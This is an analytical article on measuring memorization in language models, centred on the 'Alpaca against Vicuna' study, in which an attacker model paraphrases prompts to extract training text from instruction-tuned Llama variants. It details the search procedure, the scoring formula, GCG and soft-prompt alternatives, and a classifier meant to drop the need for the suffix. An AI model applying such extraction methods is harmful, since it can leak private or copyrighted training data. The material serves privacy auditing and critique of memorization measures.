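# Extracting memorized training data with optimized instruction prompts (Alpaca against Vicuna)

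## How memorization in language models is measured

Memorization is a language model's ability to reproduce a text because that text was in its training data. Researchers usually test for it by giving a model the opening of a training text and comparing its output with the true continuation. Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024), in *Alpaca against Vicuna*, tested whether an instruction found with the help of a second language model can draw out more of a text than its own opening does. For models tuned to follow instructions, the outputs from such instructions overlapped with the training text 23.7% more on average, in relative terms, than the outputs of the usual test.

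Measuring memorization matters for privacy and copyright because companies train models on web text that includes phone numbers, email addresses and whole books. An auditor's estimate of how much of this text a model can reproduce depends heavily on the measure used.

### Base models and their tuned versions

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train on a very large text collection to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The base model continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning is a shorter second round of training on example requests and suitable answers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that developers also use this stage to give a model a uniform chat persona and to train it to decline certain requests.

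The study's title comes from one family of such models. Meta released the base model Llama in 2023, and research groups soon tuned it into versions that they named after the llama's relatives, among them Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu. The title suggests one tuned model attacking another. In the main experiments Alpaca and Vicuna are both targets, and the attacker is a different model, Zephyr. Kassem and colleagues tested the following tuned models alongside their base models (sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model):

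| Base model | Tuned version | Data for the tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Alpaca, 7 and 13 billion | 52,000 demonstrations generated with GPT-3.5 |
| Llama | Vicuna, 7 billion | 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared |
| Llama | Tulu, 7 and 30 billion | a mixture of human and GPT examples |
| Falcon | Falcon-Instruct, 7 billion | the Baize chat dataset |
| OLMo | OLMo-Instruct, 7 billion | the Tulu 2 mixture and UltraFeedback |

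Tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a passage of Llama's training text that Alpaca reproduces almost certainly entered at the base stage. Running both models on the same passages therefore shows how tuning changes the output. However, Llama's original training data is not public, so Kassem and colleagues took their passages from RedPajama, a public attempt to rebuild it, and had to presume that Llama had seen them. Falcon and OLMo have less of this problem because researchers can inspect their training data.

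### The prefix test

The standard procedure follows *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). It splits a training text into a prefix p and a suffix s, then gives the model f only the prefix. If the model outputs exactly the suffix, so that f(p) = s, the text counts as memorized. This is usually called discoverable memorization, and it is a form of verbatim memorization because the copy must be exact. For example, if the training data contains the line "My phone number is 555-6789", a model that completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789" has memorized the line.

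Carlini and colleagues used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, and required the output to match the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) of the training text exactly. By this standard, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of its training collection, the Pile. A model can also produce an exact match by guessing, since number sequences and stock phrases are easy to complete. To check for this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of a test set weighted towards often-repeated passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile.

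### From exact copies to close ones

Exact matching misses near-copies. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Pythia 12B was prompted with a 50-token prefix and its output was compared with the true 50-token suffix. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix. The model ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding chose a different token, and the output then drifted from the original. The token-level edit distance between the output and the true suffix was only 16%, but exact matching counts the passage as not memorized.

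A second attempt could have reversed that verdict. When Hayes and colleagues sampled among the likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, each attempt had a 16.2% chance of producing the exact suffix. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 16.2%, this passes 90% at the fourteenth attempt.

Many researchers therefore use approximate memorization, which only requires the output to be close to s. The required similarity varies. In slides for a 2024 talk, Kassem and colleagues list one group that counted a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 as a successful extraction and another that required more than 0.75 on BLEU, a different overlap score. Kassem and colleagues set no cut-off in their own definition. They consider a text s approximately memorized if some prompt makes the model produce an output highly similar to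 it, and their main results are average similarity scores. Their definition also drops the requirement that the prompt be the original prefix.

A graded score also suits the length of the passages in "Alpaca against Vicuna", which run to 200, 300 or 500 tokens. The paper uses 33% of each passage as the prefix and 67% as the suffix, a ratio based on an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations. The longest passages therefore have a prefix of 167 tokens and a suffix of 333. Reproducing 333 tokens exactly is much harder than reproducing the 50 that Carlini and colleagues used, so a yes-or-no test would probably have returned "no" in almost every case.

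Alpaca against Vicuna uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. For example, the target "the cat sat on the mat" and the output "the cat lay on a mat" share the four words "the cat on mat". The target has six words, so recall, the share of the target that the output recovers, is 4/6, or 0.67. Dividing by the output's length, also six words, gives the same figure. But the longest unbroken run of words the two texts share is "the cat".

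A model's output can therefore score fairly high without containing a long verbatim copy. Even without memorization, some overlap is expected, because any two English passages share common words in some order. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) puts the score for unrelated book passages at about 0.18. This baseline matters for interpreting the results of Kassem and colleagues, many of which are only a little above 0.2. However, it was measured on prose from old books, and the baseline for program code or scientific papers may differ.

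### Why the prefix test can undercount

Chat software wraps each message in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. A prefix placed in the user's turn becomes a message to answer rather than a fragment to continue, and the suffix has to follow a marker that wasn't there in the training text. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on three instruction-tuned models. They drew 50,000 web passages at random and calculated the probability of the true next 32 tokens after each prefix. With the template, measured memorization fell substantially for every model and every prefix length. The weights were the same with and without the template, so the drop reflects the form of the test rather than a loss of stored text.

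Kassem and colleagues also found that most of their tuned models had lower prefix scores than the base models, which they say creates "a false sense of higher privacy".

Adding text before the prefix can make a passage easier or harder to recover, so the prefix alone is not always the best prompt. When Satvaty and colleagues put another document before the prefix, more passages became unrecoverable than recoverable, but some could be recovered only this way, including the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn". Given only the first 32 tokens, Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigned the next 32 a probability of about 6 in ten billion. The probability rose to about 1 in 6,700 when those tokens followed retrieved text that included a forum exchange about a word for someone who loves silence.

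Results also depend on the choice of prefix, including its length. In the weighted test set of Carlini and colleagues, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Some memorized text therefore appears only when the tester supplies a long prefix.

Xu and colleagues studied the effect of the prefix's position. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens, of which about 2% came from public-domain books and the rest from educational web pages. Each book passage was 8,192 tokens long and filled the context window, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. They controlled how often each passage appeared in training, from once to 128 times, with 500 passages at each frequency. Then they ran the prefix test with offsets from 0 to 2,048 tokens, where the offset is the number of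 tokens skipped before the prefix begins.

Recall was strong at offset 0. With a 500-token prefix, a 500-token suffix and 128 exposures, the average ROUGE-L score was 0.744 for the smallest model and 0.965 for the largest. Given only the first 50 tokens, the largest model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 passages.

Recall fell sharply when the prefix began further into a passage. In one passage that Xu and colleagues print, the smallest model reproduced the suffix almost perfectly from offset 0, but matched only the first few tokens from offset 128 and scattered fragments from offset 2,048. A tester who started at offset 128 would have concluded that the model had hardly memorized the passage. Longer prefixes improved recall at the later offsets but never fully restored it, while at offset 0 the smaller models did best with short prefixes. More context therefore reveals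 more memorization only at some positions. The training layout may have made the decline steeper, since each repeated passage began at the first position of the window. The decline could be gentler in models trained with repeated text at varying positions.

A further experiment shows that a model can learn much about a passage without reproducing it in the prefix test. Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each sequence with unrelated book text, so that the repeated part came late in the window. ROUGE-L stayed at about 0.18, the floor for unrelated text, even after 256 exposures. But for the largest model, perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens that a model treats as plausible at each step, fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.5 after 256. Xu and colleagues present the arrangement as a defence against leakage, and it did prevent verbatim copying from a prefix. However,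 the prefix test cannot show whether another kind of prompt could extract more of what the model had learned.

### The original prefix as an upper bound

Despite these problems, researchers have often treated the result of a prefix test as an upper limit on memorization. Nasr and colleagues distinguish discoverable memorization from extractable memorization, where an adversary without access to the training data constructs a prompt that makes the model produce the text. The tester has a large advantage over that adversary, because the tester knows the exact words that came before s in training, and training made the model more likely to produce s after those words. Nasr and colleagues therefore write that discoverable memorization "captures an upper bound" on what a model has memorized. Carlini and colleagues describe prompting with training prefixes as a measurement of the worst case, and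 thought a correct audit would probably require it.

This claim is reasonable for attackers who lack the training data, but it is unproven as a limit on all possible prompts, and the Keats example already counts against it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a 2025 study, gives a general reason for doubt by pointing out that any prompt biases the output, so extraction searches only part of what the model has learned and undercounts memorization.

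*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the output of models given no prompt with their output when given 50-token prefixes from the training data, and checked both against the full training collections. In three of four pairings of model and collection, the models reproduced about as much training text without a prompt as with a prefix, or more. The clearest case was OLMo 3 32B, whose average near-verbatim recall was 0.025 without a prompt and 0.009 with a prefix. Most of the reproduced text was duplicated licences, code and templates. Because the comparison counts any training text a model emits, it does not show that a given passage is more likely to be reproduced without its prefix.

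Kassem and colleagues tested the assumption separately for each passage. If the original prefix p gives an upper bound for a passage, no other prompt should produce an output closer to the suffix s than f(p) is, so one better prompt refutes the bound for that passage. Such a prompt is trivial to write if it may contain s, for instance as an instruction to repeat the text below, followed by s. The assumption is therefore only worth testing with prompts that reveal no more of s than p does.

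## How an attacker model searches for better prompts

Kassem and colleagues search for better prompts by trial and error. One language model turns the training text into a question, a second model rewords the question many times, and the target model answers every version. They score each prompt by how closely its answer matches the suffix, subtract a penalty for wording the prompt shares with the suffix, and keep the prompt with the highest score.

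### The search step by step

The search runs separately for each passage and each target model:

1. GPT-4 receives the whole passage, suffix included, and writes the first prompt. Kassem and colleagues instructed it to "generate a question that asks for the generation of the paragraph" and to keep the question abstract and fairly short.
2. The attacker model, Zephyr 7B, receives this prompt and an instruction to paraphrase it. It produces 24 versions.
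3. The target model answers all 24, and the formula scores each prompt together with its answer.
4. The highest-scoring version becomes the starting point for the next round, in which Zephyr paraphrases it another 24 times.
5. After three rounds, the prompt with the highest score from any round becomes the optimized prompt.

The target therefore answers 72 paraphrases per passage, while the prefix test gives it one attempt.

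The search does not train any of the three models. Zephyr receives only the instruction and the last winning prompt, not the target's answers or the scores, so the only feedback it gets is which prompt was selected. Nothing carries over from one passage to the next. This procedure, known as best-of-n or rejection sampling, draws n candidates and keeps only the best.

Three rounds of paraphrasing change a prompt a great deal. The edit distance between the first prompt and the optimized one was between 0.80 and 0.88, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. Some of the results are not complete sentences. One optimized prompt begins "permanently or temporarily remove my presence from Facebook". To look for stock phrases that might explain the improvement, Kassem and colleagues collected the most frequent sequences of one to five words in the optimized prompts. Exchanging these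 for their counterparts in the first prompts did not improve the results, so the search does not seem to have found a reusable trigger phrase.

### The scoring formula

The formula gives each candidate prompt p a score O:

O(p) = α · LCS(M(p), suffix) − (1 − α) · LCS(p, suffix)

Here p is any prompt, not only the original prefix, M(p) is the target's answer to it, and LCS is the ROUGE-L score. The first term, the output overlap, measures how much of the suffix the answer recovers. The second term, the prompt overlap, measures how much of the suffix the prompt already contains. It penalizes prompts that simply include the suffix and ask the model to repeat it. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms, and a lower α makes the penalty for shared wording heavier.

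One of the paper's examples is a source file that opens with a Microsoft copyright notice and the standard Apache License header. GPT-4's first prompt closely paraphrases the licence's terms one by one. The target's answer had an output overlap of 0.575, but the prompt overlap was 0.523. The optimized prompt leaves out most of the terms and explains in general language why source files need a licence header. It mentions Microsoft and the Apache License, and ends by introducing the code snippet. Output overlap rose to 0.938 and prompt overlap fell to 0.158.

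With α = 0.4, the value that Kassem and colleagues used for code passages of 200 and 300 tokens, the two scores work out as follows:

- First prompt: 0.4 × 0.575 − 0.6 × 0.523 = −0.08
- Optimized prompt: 0.4 × 0.938 − 0.6 × 0.158 = +0.28

About 60% of this gain comes from the lower prompt overlap and 40% from the better output. A prompt can therefore rise in the ranking mainly by sharing fewer words with the suffix. In another of the paper's examples, about a Java class in the Apache Hive database software, the whole gain came from the output, as output overlap rose from 0.096 to 0.490 while prompt overlap stayed at 0.075.

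### How well the penalty prevents copying

Kassem and colleagues chose α by trying several values on 20% of their dataset, then applied the chosen values to all of it. The values differ widely:

| Passage length | Web text (C4, Common Crawl) | Code (GitHub) | Papers (ArXiv) | Books | Falcon's web text (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 300 tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
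| 500 tokens | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A simple calculation, which the paper does not include, shows how much protection each value of α offers. Suppose a prompt contains the entire passage with an instruction to repeat it, and the target does so. Output overlap and prompt overlap are then both about 1, so the score is about α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1. At α = 0.4 the score is about −0.2. A prompt that neither recovers nor reveals any of the passage scores higher, so the penalty discourages this kind of copying as intended.

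At α = 0.8, the copying prompt scores 0.6. A typical optimized prompt in the study, with an output overlap of about 0.22 and a prompt overlap of about 0.09, scores only about 0.16. With these typical figures, copying scores higher once α exceeds about 0.54. Two settings in the table, code at 500 tokens and Falcon at 500 tokens, use a higher α than that.

The search did not necessarily produce copies. Zephyr never sees the passage, only paraphrases of GPT-4's question, so a long copied stretch would have to come from GPT-4's first prompt. Kassem and colleagues also check prompt overlap separately by comparing it with the overlap between the original prefix and the suffix. For Tulu on code at 500 tokens, the averages were 0.129 for the optimized prompts and 0.124 for the prefixes, which rules out large-scale copying. For Falcon at 500 tokens, the formula offers almost no protection, so ruling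 out copying depends on this separate check, but the paper's tables of prompt overlap cover only Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu.

### What changes the results

A stronger attacker model did not reliably find better prompts. When Kassem and colleagues replaced Zephyr with GPT-4, they found that Zephyr did better by 0.05 ROUGE-L on 200-token passages. Its lead shrank at 300 tokens, and at 500 tokens GPT-4 matched or overtook it, most clearly on scientific papers. They suggest that long passages require more skill at summarizing. In an earlier version of the paper, they put Zephyr's overall advantage at 2.4% and called it small. GPT-4's greater ability probably helped little because the search gives the attacker no scores or answers to reason about and requires only varied paraphrases.

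Using the target as its own attacker worked less well. On 200-token passages, Tulu was 7.21% less effective than Zephyr at attacking Tulu. This is some evidence that the method does not depend on a model having special access to its own memory, although Tulu may just be worse at paraphrasing.

The search also works without GPT-4. Kassem and colleagues had Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, write the first prompt for Alpaca at 200 tokens. The resulting scores were 4% below those with GPT-4, but 12.62% above Alpaca's scores on the prefix test and 6.12% above the base model's.

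Alpaca against Vicuna reports that performance rose with each of the three rounds. It predicts that further rounds would help but would take more computation. Part of the rise comes from the number of attempts, since each round adds 24 more chances of a good score.

In the most important variation, Kassem and colleagues had GPT-4 write the first prompts from the prefix alone. In the main experiments GPT-4 reads the suffix first, so information about the suffix can pass into the prompt even when the exact words do not. Without the suffix, results were about the same in most domains and better in some, but scores for code and books were much lower at first. The earlier version of the paper attributes this to the length of the prefixes. In these domains 200 tokens may correspond to as few as 20 words, so the prefix, a third of the passage, contains very little information. The gap closed after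 the researchers measured prefixes in whole words instead of tokens, which made them longer.

This result supports the method, but it does not show that the search can work without the suffix. In the abstract of the published version, Kassem and colleagues describe the test as a change to the first prompt in the setup where the tester knows the full text. So the formula probably still compared every answer with the true suffix to select the best prompts.

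Kassem and colleagues also suggest that optimized prompts may be universal, meaning that a prompt found for one tuned model would work on another. Their evidence is that the optimized prompts' scores were similar across Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu, with a cosine similarity of around 0.9, though the correlations between the scores were more modest, from 0.57 to 0.69. The similarity could equally mean that the same passages are easy to extract from all three models, which share a base model. The paper reports no direct test, such as giving Alpaca's optimized prompts to Vicuna.

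### Gradient-based and other methods

The search needs only black-box access, meaning the tester can send prompts and read answers but cannot look inside the target model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the main rival method in the paper, needs white-box access to the model's weights. Researchers first used GCG to find text that makes models produce harmful content. To apply it to memorization, Kassem and colleagues started from the original prefix and ran GCG for thirty epochs per passage. At each step, GCG uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would make the true suffix more probable, tries the most promising ones and keeps the best.

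GCG cannot optimize the formula above directly, because ROUGE-L counts matching words and has no gradient, so it optimizes the probability of the suffix instead. GCG also tends to turn the prefix into an unnatural string, which a filter could detect, while Zephyr's prompts mostly read like ordinary questions.

Despite its greater access, GCG uncovered only about 1% more than the prefix test, which was less than the paraphrasing search uncovered. GCG was also slower, taking about 12 minutes per passage on two V100 graphics processors, compared with 1.30 minutes for the search. At these rates, the study's 15,000 Llama passages would take about two weeks per target with the search and four months with GCG.

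The scores are harder to compare than the compute. Kassem and colleagues ran GCG only on the base model and the search on the tuned models, so the two methods were never tested on the same model. GCG's prompts also stayed close to the prefix, and the tuned models handle prefixes poorly. The results don't show how GCG would perform on Alpaca if it started from a question.

A third method, Reverse-LM, uses a language model trained on text in reverse order. Given a suffix, the model predicts the words that might have come before it, and the tester uses these as the prompt. Reverse-LM had the lowest scores of all the methods in most settings. Kassem and colleagues used a reversed Pythia model with only 160 million parameters, so the prompts reflected Pythia's predictions rather than what Llama had learned. The prompts also overlapped more with the suffix than the original prefixes did (0.200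 against 0.124 on code, for example), so shared wording alone is evidently not enough to make a model produce the rest of a passage.

Other researchers use soft prompts instead of readable ones. A soft prompt is a series of numerical vectors that the tester trains with gradients and attaches to the prefix. This also requires full access to the model. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 version that raised extraction by up to 9.3%. A newer version, in *CoSPED* (Yang, Fok and Thing, 2025), raised the share of 50-token suffixes that GPT-Neo 1.3B copied exactly from 45.0% to 65.2%. The model still receives the original prefix, so these methods strengthen the prefix test rather than replace it.

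### Searching without the suffix

The scoring formula requires the suffix, which an outside attacker would not have, so Kassem and colleagues trained a classifier to replace the formula. The classifier predicts whether a prompt will trigger memorized text without using the target model's answer or the training passage.

The training data came from the search itself. Kassem and colleagues labeled each round's winning prompt "optimized" and its 23 losing prompts "non-optimized". Because the losing prompts far outnumbered the winning ones, they discarded many of the losing prompts. They combined the data from different targets and passage lengths and trained one classifier per domain, using DeBERTa-v3-large, a model designed for reading text rather than generating it. They used 80% of the 20,000 samples for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

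The classifiers reached an average macro F1 score of 70%. For a given label, F1 combines the share of the classifier's picks that are correct with the share of all prompts with that label that it finds. Macro F1 averages this score over the two labels. If the labels are evenly balanced, random guessing scores about 50%, so the classifiers had learned something but still made many mistakes.

They also learned something different from what an attacker needs, because the labels record which prompt won a round, not how much training text it brought out. A losing prompt for an easy passage can be far more effective than a winning prompt for a hard one. GPT-4's first prompt for the licence header had an output overlap of 0.575 and still lost to later paraphrases, while the winning prompt for a web page about deleting a Facebook account reached only 0.269. Prompts also won partly because of low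 prompt overlap, which does not measure what the target memorized. Finally, the paper does not mention splitting the data by passage, so paraphrases of the same question may have ended up in both the training and the test data. That would make the 70% too high.

The decisive experiment would replace the formula with the classifier in the search and measure how much text the resulting prompts recover, but the paper reports no such result. Kassem and colleagues call the classifier a step towards practical attacks and propose to improve it by giving it the prefix along with the question.

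Later work uses the target's output as its signal instead. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) considers an attacker who knows a prefix and can see the model's token probabilities. The attacker generates many possible suffixes and ranks them to find the one that was in the training data. *Retracing the Past* (2025) optimizes prompts to keep the target's next-token uncertainty high, because models are more likely to emit memorized text in that state. An attacker can measure this uncertainty without any training text, but cannot use it to choose which passage the model emits.

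## What the optimized prompts recovered and how much of it was memorized

Averaged over passage lengths, the optimized prompts scored higher than the prefix test for all three 7-billion-parameter Llama-family models and in all five kinds of text. Most gains were only a few hundredths in ROUGE-L, and a control with books the models had not seen in training suggests that much of the overlap would have arisen without memorization.

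### Scores by model and domain

Kassem and colleagues tested the Llama family on 15,000 passages, 1,000 from each of five domains at each of three lengths (200, 300 and 500 tokens). They tested Falcon on 3,000 web passages, also 1,000 per length. For OLMo, they report 16,000 passages from six domains, including Reddit posts and Project Gutenberg books, although 1,000 per domain at each length would make 18,000.

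The table shows ROUGE-L scores averaged over the three lengths. In each pair, the first number is for the prefix test and the second is for the optimized prompt. The bottom row averages the five domains.

| Domain | Base model (prefix only) | Alpaca | Vicuna | Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (GitHub) | 0.291 | 0.270 → 0.322 | 0.273 → 0.325 | 0.274 → 0.359 |
| Papers (ArXiv) | 0.183 | 0.179 → 0.228 | 0.213 → 0.232 | 0.207 → 0.237 |
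| Web text (Common Crawl) | 0.190 | 0.155 → 0.214 | 0.205 → 0.213 | 0.170 → 0.221 |
| Web text (C4) | 0.203 | 0.143 → 0.203 | 0.191 → 0.201 | 0.137 → 0.210 |
| Books | 0.208 | 0.131 → 0.221 | 0.198 → 0.223 | 0.172 → 0.233 |
| Average | 0.215 | 0.176 → 0.238 | 0.216 → 0.239 | 0.192 → 0.252 |

The headline figure of 23.7% is a relative gain. Alpaca's ROUGE-L score on C4, for example, rises from 0.143 to 0.203, which is a relative gain of 42% but an absolute gain of only 6 points (a point is 0.01). Across all 15 pairs in the table, the average rises from 0.195 to 0.243, or about 5 points. Kassem and colleagues also report this absolute gain, as "a 5% increase", so the paper gives two very different percentages for much the same result.

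Tulu had the largest absolute gain, on code at 500 tokens, where its score rose from 0.247 to 0.363. Vicuna gained about 2 points on average. The prefix test did better than the optimized prompts in 4 of the 45 combinations of model, domain and length, all of them at 200 tokens and three of them with Vicuna. It led by the most on scientific papers, where Vicuna scored 0.225 with the prefix and 0.199 with the optimized prompt. In that setting, the scoring formula gave prompt overlap four times the weight of output overlap, so the search may have rejected prompts that produced better answers.

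The three models' optimized scores are close together, so the size of the gain depends mostly on how badly a model did with the prefix. Alpaca did worst, and its prefix score on books, 0.131, is below the roughly 0.18 that Xu and colleagues measured for unrelated book passages. Short answers may be part of the reason. In the preprint, Kassem and colleagues specify the recall version of ROUGE-L, so a short answer cannot score high and a long one isn't penalized for extra words. A request for a whole passage probably draws a longer answer than a bare fragment does, but the paper gives no output lengths, so the size of this effect is unknown.

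Kassem and colleagues found the same pattern for Falcon, OLMo, Alpaca 13B and Tulu 30B. They tested Tulu 30B only on 200-token passages from three domains because they had limited computing power.

### Tuned models compared with the base model

On the prefix test alone, Alpaca and Tulu look safer than the base model, averaging 0.176 and 0.192 against its 0.215, while Vicuna's average is almost the same as the base model's. With optimized prompts, all three tuned models scored higher than the base model did with prefixes, by about 0.02 for Alpaca and Vicuna and 0.04 for Tulu. The difference was largest on scientific papers and almost zero on C4. Kassem and colleagues report an average relative increase of 12.4%.

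This comparison changes both the model and the prompt. The base model received prefixes and the gradient-based GCG prompts, but never the paraphrasing search. In the preprint, Kassem and colleagues offer two explanations for the tuned model's lead. Instruction tuning may make stored knowledge easier to draw out, or their search may suit tuned models, in which case a similar method for base models may not have been found yet. They write in their conclusion that the result "does not imply" that tuned models regurgitate more training data or are more vulnerable.

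The scores do support the narrower claim that a tuned model's low score on prefix prompts is poor evidence that it would reveal little under other prompts. Ranking tuned and base models by risk would require an equally thorough prompt search on both.

### A control with unseen books

The scores above all come from text that the models had presumably seen in training. Running the same procedure on unseen text shows how much overlap arises without memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that every memorization claim needs this comparison, and that the unseen text should resemble the training text as closely as possible. In one of their experiments, OLMo 2 32B completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data. The rate was about 1.8% for passages from entries created after its training,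 so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A baseline matters even more for ROUGE-L, which counts much shorter fragments.

Kassem and colleagues ran a control on the BookMIA dataset. Their method scored 23.3 out of 100 on members (books in the training data) and 16.7 on non-members. The non-member score is 72% of the member score, so most of the overlap on this dataset does not require training on the book. The remaining 6.6 points are evidence of memorization, provided the two sets of books are otherwise alike.

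*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the dataset, describes the members as 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and the non-members as 50 books first published in 2023. Each book supplies 100 snippets of 512 words. The members and non-members therefore differ in both fame and publication date. According to *Tag&Tab* (2025), 34 of the 50 member books also appear in the Gutenberg collection, which consists mainly of older works out of copyright.

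Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how easily the two groups can be told apart. They trained a simple classifier on the words in 80% of the snippets and tested it on the rest, without using a language model. It reached an AUC of 91.4%, compared with 88.0% for the best published attack that did use one. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member ranks above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing would score 50%. Recurring character names might have helped the classifier, so Das and colleagues repeated the test with data split so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets, and it still reached 80.3%.

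Some of the 6.6-point gap may therefore come from differences in style, or from online summaries and quotations of famous books. The choice of books also makes a large gap more likely, because books that ChatGPT is known to have memorized are not typical training text.

More importantly, Kassem and colleagues also omit prefix-test scores for the two groups, so the control does not show how much the search itself raised the scores of unseen books. If it raised them as much as those of training books, the 5-point gain in the main results would not be evidence of memorization. The non-member score of 16.7 is close to Xu and colleagues' floor for unrelated books, so the search may have done little to raise scores on unseen text. But the two figures come from different models and passages, and Kassem and colleagues do not name the target model in their BookMIA test.

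A better control would pair each training book with a later one by the same author. Cooper and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1, matching *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which Suzanne Collins published in 2025. They removed quotations of older works from the new book, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven", then used its highest-scoring remaining passage as the threshold. This strict control still detected memorization in the 70-billion-parameter model, where passages above the threshold covered 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. The same procedure found almost no memorization of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

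### Seventy-two attempts against one

The search keeps the best of 72 paraphrases, while the prefix test uses one attempt. Even if all the paraphrases were equally good on average, their scores would vary by chance, and the best of the 72 would score above that average.

If the scores for one passage follow a normal distribution, the highest of 72 independent scores lies on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Kassem and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied, but if the standard deviation were 2 points, the highest score would be nearly 5 points above the mean, as much as the whole average gain. The real effect of picking the highest score may be smaller, because the search also selects for low prompt overlap and the later paraphrases are all derived from paraphrases selected earlier.

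A fairer baseline would sample 72 continuations of the prefix and keep the one closest to the suffix. Hayes and colleagues' work on repeated sampling suggests this would raise the prefix scores too. In the BookMIA control, members and non-members presumably both went through the full search, so selection alone should not produce the gap between them.

Selection matters less when the output is nearly exact, because a model is very unlikely to match 94% of a passage by luck in 72 attempts. But an average of 0.24 is low enough that chance matches could make up much of the gain.

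### Information in the prompts

The overlap penalty applies only to shared wording, so a prompt can still contain a great deal of information in other words. One of Kassem and colleagues' examples comes from a web page about a radio programme on two babies switched at birth. GPT-4's first prompt mentions a secret revealed "after 43 years", which the optimized prompt changes to "following forty-three years". The optimized prompt also changes "accidentally switched" to "unintentional swapping", but it keeps the names of both women and the reporter. Prompt overlap fell from 0.219 to 0.103, although the model received almost the same facts.

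Names matter even more in code. In the Apache Hive example, the optimized prompt asks how to implement the class GetPrimaryKeysOperation and what five other named classes do. The Java file imports all five. A model trained on other Hive files that use these classes could write the import lines and the class declaration from the names, without having memorized this file. The names add little to the penalty because they are a small part of the suffix.

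However, the names cannot explain the whole result. GPT-4's first prompt contained the same names, plus the package and the parent class, yet the optimized prompt produced about five times the output overlap while giving less information. The new wording made a difference, but it may have worked by making the model write code in the expected form rather than by drawing out memorized text from the file.

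Cooper and colleagues found that a prompt search can succeed on text that was not in the model's training data. They used a method by Schwarzschild and colleagues that counts a text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. With a slightly looser rule for success, the search worked on Llama 2 13B for both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark reused some of its words. Kassem and colleagues' search penalizes such overlap, which helps guard against false positives from shared wording but not from other causes.

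The same problem has come up in later work. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticizes a study of copyrighted books because its prompts, which were detailed plot summaries, risk leaking the text they are supposed to extract, and because it has no negative controls. Those summaries resemble the questions that GPT-4 writes from a full passage.

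In one variation, GPT-4 saw only the prefix, so its questions could not leak facts from the suffix. Most scores did not fall much, which is the best evidence against leakage as the main explanation. The result makes leakage a weaker explanation for web text and papers than for code and books, where the scores depended on longer prefixes.

### Licence headers and other boilerplate

Some text is so common that reproducing it reveals little about any one document. The highest-scoring example in the paper is a Microsoft source file with the Apache License header. The model has memorized the license, but could have learned it from many other files.

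In the preprint's opening illustration, the optimized prompt raised output overlap from 0.21 to 0.74 by making the model write a GNU licence notice. The notice has the placeholder "Author Name" and an example.com email address instead of a real author's details. The model was filling in a template, so the high score does not show that it had memorized who wrote the file.

Code scored highest of the five domains with both prefixes and optimized prompts, probably in part because of boilerplate. But boilerplate in code does not explain the average gain, since the Llama family still gains about 4.5 points without the code passages, compared with 4.8 across all five domains. Web pages and papers also contain stock phrases, and Kassem and colleagues do not report scores with common text removed.

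### A membership test on the outputs

The preprint has an appendix, "Is This Really Memorized Text?", that the published version leaves out. In it, Kassem and colleagues applied membership inference, a family of tests that estimate whether a text was in a model's training data. They tested the outputs from the prefix test, the outputs from the optimized prompts and the real training texts. They report an AUC for each group, where a higher value means the test rated the texts as more like training data.

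| Passages | Prefix outputs | Optimized outputs | Real training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, 200 tokens | 0.997 | 0.942 | 0.787 |
| Code, 200 tokens | 0.996 | 0.983 | 0.865 |
| Common Crawl, 300 tokens | 0.936 | 0.977 | 0.870 |
| C4, 200 tokens | 0.267 | 0.431 | 0.641 |
| Papers, 300 tokens | 0.541 | 0.479 | 0.794 |

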